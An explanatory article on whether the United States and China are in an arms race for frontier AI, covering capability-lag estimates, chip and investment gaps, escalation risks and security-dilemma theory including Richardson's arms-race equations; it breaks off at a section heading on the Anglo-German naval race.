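# Arms races between states for frontier AI, and what happens when the leader weakens

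## What does it mean for states to race for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China lead its development, and many officials in both countries see it as a source of national power. A race begins when one government speeds up, or lets its companies speed up, because it fears what the other would do with a better system. Systems built in a hurry may be unsafe, and a state that expects to lose may look for other ways to stop its rival, even by attacking it. Researchers disagree on whether these dangers grow or shrink when the leading state, currently the United States, slows down, loses its lead, or stops setting rules and protecting allies.

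Some of that disagreement arises because people who talk about "the AI race" can mean different things by the race, its prize and its leader.

### The prize

Today's systems matter less to the argument than what may follow them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. Researchers use different thresholds for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the kind of test batteries psychologists use on people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires parity with the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first threshold well before the second, so people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

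Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. (Since September 2026 US officials have used "super intelligence" for AI in general, a much looser sense.) It could follow AGI quickly through a feedback loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that help more. The fast version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

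Faster growth alone would interest any government, but the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage alarms governments. Such an advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. It is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating everyone may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

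Among nuclear powers, the obstacle to dominance is the other side's ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence too, perhaps because its AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or because its defences could stop every missile. Nobody knows whether AI could make this possible. The political scientist James Fearon, as reported by Rendall and colleagues, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

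### Three contests under one name

In an arms race, each side's effort is partly a response to the other's. Under a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979, two states are in an arms race when they are roughly comparable in strength, their defence policies depend heavily on each other, and both raise military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year in real terms, and growth in an arms race at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applied this definition to military AI and concluded that the competition did not meet it. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre still put AI's share at roughly 1% in a later interview with Luisa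 Rodriguez. He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe.

Wallace's yardstick is military spending, but private companies pay for most AI development, so a fierce contest over frontier AI might hardly show in a defence budget. It seems more useful to ask whether the effort is reciprocal. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation, where two states adopt the same technology at the same time for their own reasons. One test is whether Washington would slow down if Beijing did. If American companies are driven by customers and competition with each other rather than by a Chinese rival, a Chinese pause would do little to slow them.

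A race to a finish line is different because it ends, and the first to arrive takes a lasting prize. The White House adopted this picture in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which likened the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that AI has no moment comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to disable the loser permanently, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and they suspect that politicians who talk of winning have not thought that far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which advises against racing, also infers that a state racing to superintelligence is probably aiming for a decisive strategic advantage. A military finish line therefore exists only if such an advantage is attainable and lasts.

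Recent experience suggests that a lead in software is unlikely to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's account of three Chinese companies that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that as long as state spies can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), a rival with enough skill can catch up by stealing them.

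Hardware advances spread more slowly, and leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. A system that improved itself fast enough might also gain a lead before anyone could copy it. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because electricity and factories limit progress. They are reasoning from how other technologies have behaved, which is least reliable for self-improving AI.

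Ordinary economic competition can happen without a finish line or an enemy. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A company in second place can do very well, since customers also care about price, speed and reliability. But slow competition can still remake the balance of power. Scharre recalls that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. This shift happened without a finish line, so a government can have good reason to worry about falling behind even if superintelligence never comes.

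A sensible government would act differently in each of these kinds of competition. In a market, a month of extra safety testing costs roughly a month of sales. In an arms race, a state that takes that month loses some relative strength, which it can hope to recover. If both sides there would rather spend less, a deal that each can check leaves both better off. If the race has a finish line, the same delay could lose a state everything. The leader then has reason to cut corners near the end, and the laggard, the competitor that is behind, has reason to stop the leader before it finishes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model in which the size of the winner's advantage helps determine whether a state does better by racing or pausing.

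Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, Compton put the limit at three in a million.

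A government that believes there is a finish line has these incentives even if it is wrong. It will race, and its rival will see this and may conclude that it should race too. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race can create one in this way.

### Companies build, governments shape

The Manhattan Project was a government programme, but private companies develop frontier AI, largely because it has many commercial uses. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is useful in almost every industry, and so attracts civilian customers and investors. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" that already aim at superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government set up its own programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first.

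Governments can influence the race without owning the laboratories, most obviously by controlling access to chips. Frontier systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips. A large share of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, and the US government restricts which of them China may buy. Governments also provide money, as customers and as backers of factories and power plants. They can impose secrecy by deciding how well companies must guard their models and what they may publish. They also make the laws that AI companies must follow. Early in his second term, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, and his administration then began removing other rules that it thought would slow them down.

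Private companies' role in developing frontier AI makes the race harder to interpret and to stop. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether an American product launch reflects a commercial decision or a national one. A president who promised restraint would need enough power over several companies to keep that promise. The models are also stored in commercial data centres, which Arbel and Tokson consider easier targets for spies than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

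Companies also have a stake in the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, invoke the race to resist regulation. The rivalry may still be real, but it is worth checking who benefits from the claim that a country must not slow down.

### Three kinds of leader

When people ask what happens if "the leader" weakens, they may mean the state with the best AI, including the strongest models and the chips, electricity and engineers to build the next ones. On most measures, that is the United States. They may instead mean the state that protects allies and upholds order at its own expense. The literature calls this state a hegemon, though "stabilising leader" is a plainer term. Or they may mean the state that can bring other governments together to make rules.

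The United States has long led in technology, guaranteed its allies' security and convened international negotiations, but a state can weaken in one of these roles without losing the others. After the Soviet Union beat the United States into orbit in October 1957, American guarantees to NATO stood, and two years later Washington hosted the conference that produced the Antarctic Treaty. In July 1969, days after American astronauts had walked on the Moon, President Nixon told reporters on Guam that Asian allies would have to carry more of their own defence. The United States was still the technological leader, and that November it opened arms-limitation talks with Moscow. In 1997 Canada brought governments together to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States stayed out of the treaty and kept both its military lead and its allies.

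None of these losses was total (Nixon kept the defence treaties, for example), but they show why "American decline" is too broad a term, since it covers losses with different effects. A smaller technical lead changes who might win a race. A weaker security guarantee changes what allies must do for themselves, and perhaps what an aggressor thinks it can get away with. If nobody convenes talks, rivals may find no way to arrange a slower race, even when both would prefer one.

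### The ladder of escalation

Escalation is a move to a more violent or less reversible stage of a conflict. In a race for AI, it can start long before any attack. The upper four rungs of the ladder below condense one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the lower two are ordinary parts of racing.

| Rung | What a state does |
|---|---|
| Faster development | Puts in more money and chips, and lifts rules that slow its companies |
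| Weaker safety | Shortens testing and puts less reliable systems to use |
| Espionage | Reads a rival developer's messages and spies on its staff and sites |
| Sabotage | Secretly corrupts training runs or chips; at the upper end, openly attacks cooling or power by cyber means |
| Limited strikes | Bombs or fires missiles at data centres or the power plants that feed them |
| War | Attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI |

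On the lower rungs, the main danger is accidents. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. To meet a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, even though no foreign rival was close behind. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In AI, some officials now openly defend trading safety for speed. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals do not quite match those of the people it serves).

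A state need not take the steps of escalation in order, and a step up does not always make things worse. Espionage can shrink the leader's advantage, but it can also reassure a rival that the leader is less far ahead than the rival feared. Moving from secret to open sabotage is more dangerous because a government that could have ignored a failed training run must now respond to a public attack.

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard case. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat, when a state expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. Politicians often blur the two terms, and the US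 National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for both. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones.

A strike on a rival's data centre would almost always be preventive, since training a model is not an armed attack and may never lead to one. The hard case is an intelligence explosion in progress, when a government might believe it had only weeks left to act. Some legal scholars have proposed allowing an attack when a state is about to lose its ability to forestall a threat, and they would treat the Osirak strike as such a case. As of 2006, the proposal had not gained wide acceptance, according to *Striking First*.

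## Are the United States and China racing?

The temptation to attack a rival's AI programme depends partly on how close the contest is. Most careful tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A small gap alone does not show that each country is responding to the other.

### How far behind is China?

Testers usually measure the lead as the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and the release of the older American model that performs about as well. Many estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies publish most of their best models and the leading American companies do not.

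The estimates below come from *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI; *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM is a series of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

| Published | Tester | Models tested | Skills | Lag behind the frontier |
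|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

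The two estimates from May 2026 differ by a factor of two, probably in large part because they use different tests. CAISI uses a method from school exams, which assumes that a model's chance of success on a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and then finds the abilities that best explain the results. DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of hard science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. DeepSeek's own published results put the same model only about two months behind.

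Developers can train for public tests and choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. It also notes that testers who rent Chinese models from outside providers may get degraded versions, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing coding with a bare command line and a fixed budget, while programmers use models inside elaborate tools that developers train them for.

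In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match them.

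That warning applies to every lag in the table. Each one measures how long the follower took to reach an earlier level of capability, and reaching the newest level may take longer. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of the model's cyber ability rested on a single test with 41 tasks.

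Release dates also understate the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds two months to Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, which is about seven months. It does so because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

By autumn, observers disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst reported on 5 October that the best Chinese model was 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a test on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a different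 index, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. A gap in points depends heavily on how much room a test leaves above the top scores, so the 3% figure is weak evidence that China had nearly caught up. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this forecast is based on a few weeks of news.

### Chips, money and people

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. These figures are by location, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that includes those chips. By that estimate, the top American developers still have about 16 times as much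 computing power as the Chinese ones.

Judging by how ability has grown with computing power in the past, an advantage that large should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is roughly half that. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so this estimate is rough. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because followers also benefit from published ideas, cheaper training data and stolen secrets. If this is right, China's position depends partly on American progress, and a short lag does not mean that China could soon overtake the United States.

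American AI companies also attract more private investment and earn more revenue than Chinese ones. US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, while Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put China's at $9.3 billion. These figures leave out government funds and what large technology companies spend from their own profits, both of which matter in China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

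China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that either advantage will decide the contest soon, because electricity cannot replace missing chips and 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American ones in 2025. The number of Chinese developers may matter more. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of one company would do less damage to China's effort than to the American one.

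### What Washington wants

American officials talk openly about winning, but they describe different goals. In an early executive order of his second term, President Trump declared the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI should remain the world's "gold standard". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, invoked the race to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None of these statements, all collected in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, requires the United States to reach AGI first.

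The AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", made this attitude official policy. Sacks defended the hurry by saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In September 2026 several AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Trump replied that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the time, however, his government was opening a dialogue on AI with Beijing.

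Export controls are the clearest sign that Washington is acting against a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In autumn 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed new models as a result. But the policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The government would be unlikely to make that deal if it believed it was in a short race for lasting dominance.

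### What Beijing wants

The State Council's 2017 AI plan set China's best-known goal, which is to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent plans put more weight on adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for a new generation of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines cover science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

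The leadership's views on AGI are harder to establish. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to AGI and its risks, but the Chinese term it used can also mean general-purpose AI. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to build up AI and computing industries, which suggests he was worried about waste as well as speed. Some Chinese entrepreneurs have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company's goal is AGI.

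None of these official statements describes a crash programme to reach AGI before the United States. That is weak evidence, since a government with such a programme might hide it. Segal stresses that the Party sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies towards it, including through "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving commercial technology into the armed forces. Beijing could therefore change course without much public warning. Qian warns against the opposite mistake, in which American readers take a Chinese planning document as proof that China has already achieved what the document calls for.

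### Is the race real or talked into being?

The strongest argument that the two countries are racing is that each reacts to the other. Washington restricts China's access to chips to slow it down, and DeepSeek has responded by adapting its software to chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. American officials cite China when they reject regulation. Even Amodei, in a proposal for a slower pace that Qian quotes, says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A Chinese pause would remove one of the main American arguments for speed. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes two countries that keep building more powerful models while publicly worrying about them.

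Sceptics think that much of the racing begins with talk of a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it spreads fear and makes it harder to discuss safety or cooperate. They also feared, as Arbel and Tokson do, that such rhetoric could start a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was in an all-out race to AGI or superintelligence. Scharre's objection that military spending on AI is too small for an arms race also supports doubts that the two countries are racing.

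Some people who promote the story of a race stand to gain from it. Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War" the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold data to AI developers and services to the Pentagon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes him as one of many technology executives who had made this argument for years.

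Such motives do not make the claim false, and those who believe it reply that Beijing's intentions matter less than its abilities. If Chinese companies are half a year behind, China's leaders could decide later to pursue AGI and still be close. This is a serious point, but it would justify racing against any capable rival, whatever that rival did. Qian ran into the same problem in Washington when she asked people how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, and if people always want a larger lead, no measurement of the gap could end the race.

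The evidence best fits a lopsided contest. The United States is racing by its own account, though not consistently. China wants to end its dependence on American chips, spread AI through its economy and stay near the frontier, but it has not publicly treated AGI as a finish line. A contest can be dangerous even if only one side is racing. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued the project after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

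American efforts to slow China may also give Beijing reasons to compete harder. Chip controls make dependence on foreign suppliers look dangerous, so China invests in its own suppliers, and Washington can then cite that investment as proof of the threat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this struggle has no winners and has already held back international work on AI safety.

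### Five races at once

Much of the argument assumes that there is one race to win or lose. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five: to reach AGI, to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply the rest of the world, and to the bottom on safety. (Everyone does better by staying out of the race to the bottom.)

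Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead only in the race to AGI. In national security, they think slow purchasing and a cautious culture hold American agencies back, while military-civil fusion gives China an advantage. Segal's account of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 complicates this view. They disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Yet the US military was using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time, so a frontier model was already in use on the battlefield. Kahl and Mitre base their case for a Chinese advantage on how China organises the work, and they don't measure what its forces can do with AI.

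The evidence on the economy is more concrete. American companies excel at software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. American investment abroad goes mostly to wealthy countries, which leaves room for China to offer poorer ones cheaper systems that are good enough. Sacks has said that winning means 80% of the world using American technology, a standard the United States could fail to meet even if it had the best model.

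A country can lead in one race and trail in another because the races require different things. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips and a small group of specialists. Automating factories takes machinery and managers willing to reorganise production, and selling to poor countries takes low prices and cheap loans. Success in one race can hurt a country in another. Export controls protect the American lead at the frontier but give foreign buyers a reason to look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off.

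Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. The winner of the sprint benefits over many years, but accidents and misuse reduce those benefits, so a country that arrives later and handles these problems better could end up ahead. Jackson bases this on imagined scenarios and leaves aside the extreme case in which the winner of the sprint gains a decisive strategic advantage. Of the five races, only the race to AGI could end that way.

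## How do states that seek only security end up in an arms race?

A government can join an arms race without wanting dominance. Suppose the United States and China each wanted only to be safe from the other. Each would still have to consider that its rival might find a military use for a better AI system, and the obvious protection would be to build a better system of its own. Doing so would give the rival more reason to have the same worry.

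The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them. Groups that live side by side without a common government must worry that another group will attack or dominate them, so they gather power of their own. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the preparations continue, even if nobody is greedy or mistaken.

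*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to explain why good intentions are not enough to prevent an arms race. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, and each hunter likes a share of stag best. But a hunter who runs after a passing rabbit is sure of a meal, while the others go hungry. States that want only security have similar preferences. They would most like everyone to disarm, and they would least like to be unarmed while others arm. Even when everyone has the same first choice, a hunter who doubts his companions has reason to chase the rabbit, and his companions have reason to leave if they notice his doubts.

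States also have two problems that hunters do not. A leader who sincerely wants peace cannot commit a successor to it, and many of the precautions states take also threaten other states. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but a navy that can protect a country's shipping can also sink other countries' ships.

Jervis found this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a railway, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out at considerable expense. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

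The severity of the security dilemma depends on what a state loses if it shows restraint and its rival does not. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Officials who believe that one state can win the AI race outright are in a similar position to the supporters, because they see a rival's lead as a grave threat.

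### The four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the two apart. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another army and take its land than to protect one's own. Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought it impossible, because whether a weapon looks offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at.

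Combining the two conditions produces four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | A milder dilemma: rivals can often all be safe enough. Most periods of history fit here. |
| **States can tell attack from defence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose preparations give warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

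An advantage for attack can do harm in two ways. States will tend to race if offsetting a dollar of attacking forces costs more than a dollar. They will also be tempted to strike as soon as a crisis begins if the side that strikes first is likely to win. These conditions often, but not always, occur together.

Leaders act according to which of the four worlds they think they are in, and they may be wrong. In the first decade of the twentieth century, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but European generals had watched Bismarck win short wars by attacking and expected the next war to be short too. Jervis thought Europe could have enjoyed the most stable of the four worlds in that decade if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

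Nuclear weapons complicate the scheme because nobody can defend a country against them. Yet an attacker gains nothing if the victim can still destroy it in return. Jervis therefore argues that the threat of retaliation has much the same effect as a strong defence. Maintaining that threat is also fairly cheap, and neither side has to match every missile the other builds.

### Where does AI belong?

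AI clearly belongs in the top row. A data centre that trains a customer-service model can also train one that plans air raids, and a satellite photograph of the building looks the same. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps points out that nuclear rivals could count missiles, while progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. (In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose standards that would make military AI recognisable.)

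It is harder to say whether attack or defence has the advantage, partly because the answer depends on what a state is trying to protect. If a nuclear power is trying to protect its survival, defence still seems to have the advantage. Fearon argues in the collection cited earlier that a defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect important systems from outside networks. An attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, and a small failure would be fatal.

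In cyberattacks, a defender has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Both can use the same AI model to find flaws, so the advantage may go to whoever acts faster, and hospitals and water companies are slow to update their software. Stealing AI is also easier than protecting it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites RAND's finding that frontier companies are years away from reliably stopping theft by sophisticated states.

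Today's AI therefore seems to belong in the top right for national survival and nearer the top left for conflict in cyberspace. New technology could overturn this judgement. If automated repairs reached most computers before attackers did, cyberspace would become safer. If AI could find every submarine, even nuclear powers would move into the most dangerous world.

A government may act as if that has already happened. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. In 1914, Europe's armies wrongly believed that attacking gave them the advantage, and that belief caused great damage.

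### Richardson's equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who is better known for his work on weather forecasting, turned the vicious circle into mathematics. Let x be one state's level of arms and y its rival's. His model has two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure fatigue, or how strongly the burden of its existing arms holds each state back. The terms g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival.

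Suppose that a and b are both 0.5 and the other four numbers are all 1. If both states start with no arms, they stay equal, so x can replace y in the first equation. Growth stops when 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 2. Each side reaches about 1.3 after two units of time and 1.8 after five, then slowly approaches 2.

If a and b rise to 1.2, the first equation becomes dx/dt = 0.2x + 1, which is positive at every level of arms. Each state's level of arms reaches about 9 after five units of time, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty. The build-up has no limit, even though the states' fatigue and grievances have not changed.

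The race settles down if mn > ab, because each round of increases is then smaller than the last. If the first state adds one unit of arms and keeps it, its rival eventually adds b/n units, and the first state responds to each of those with a/m units, for a total of ab/(mn). That total is 0.25 in the first example, so the increases shrink with each round, and 1.44 in the second, so they grow.

Jervis makes almost the same argument in words as Richardson does in equations. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, and the rival can respond by adding even less. An advantage for attack increases a and b, which measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 because states then adjusted their military budgets sharply in response to each other's.

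Stability depends only on the product of a and b, so one calm state can make up for a nervous one. If a is 2 and b is 0.4, with the other numbers still at 1, the arsenals settle at 15 and 7, both far above the 2 units in the first example. These numbers are invented, but they could describe a lopsided contest like the one between the United States and China.

Timing can also matter, because goodwill that would have prevented a race early on can be too weak to stop it later. If a and b are again 1.2, but goodwill replaces the grievances, with g and h at −1, equal arsenals above 5 grow without limit, while those below 5 shrink.

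Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The governments in his model cannot look ahead, bargain or bluff, and they never decide to attack. Their arms can also grow without limit, whereas real budgets run out. For AI, the model leaves out the race's finish line, and a state could react more violently as its rival got close to it.

It also treats each country as a single actor. Whatever a country's AI companies would build without a foreign rival belongs in g rather than ay.

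### Threaten or reassure?

The equations do not cover how a state should treat a rival. Jervis set out two opposite answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explains them as two ways to misjudge what another state will do.

In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival and expects it to behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides it was too gentle and punishes harder. A small quarrel can end in war this way, and the remedy is conciliation.

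In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and hopes for goodwill, but its rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival thinks it is bluffing and goes too far. The remedy in this model is to stand firm from the beginning. American chip controls would therefore be a sensible precaution, though they would be a mistake under the spiral model.

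States in a spiral can easily fail to notice it. People tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and that their rivals know this. Schoolbooks leave out the harm their country has done to others. A government may also expect a threatened state to give in, although that state is more likely to look for allies and resist.

Better information could correct these mistakes, but it would not end every arms race. A further handout from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes spirals fed by misperception from "tragic" ones, which come from competition for security. In a tragic spiral, two governments could understand each other perfectly today and still fear what the other might do with its power in ten years.

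Whether to threaten or reassure a rival depends largely on its motives. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and clear resolve. An insecure state is harder to handle because the same measures may confirm its fears.

What a concession gives away also matters. MIT OpenCourseWare warns against giving up resources that help the other side take more later. Advanced chips are one such resource, because a country can use them to train better systems long after the sale. Sharing a method for testing AI safety gives a rival much less power. Someone who believes in the spiral model could therefore support joint safety work and still object to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

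### The Anglo-German naval race

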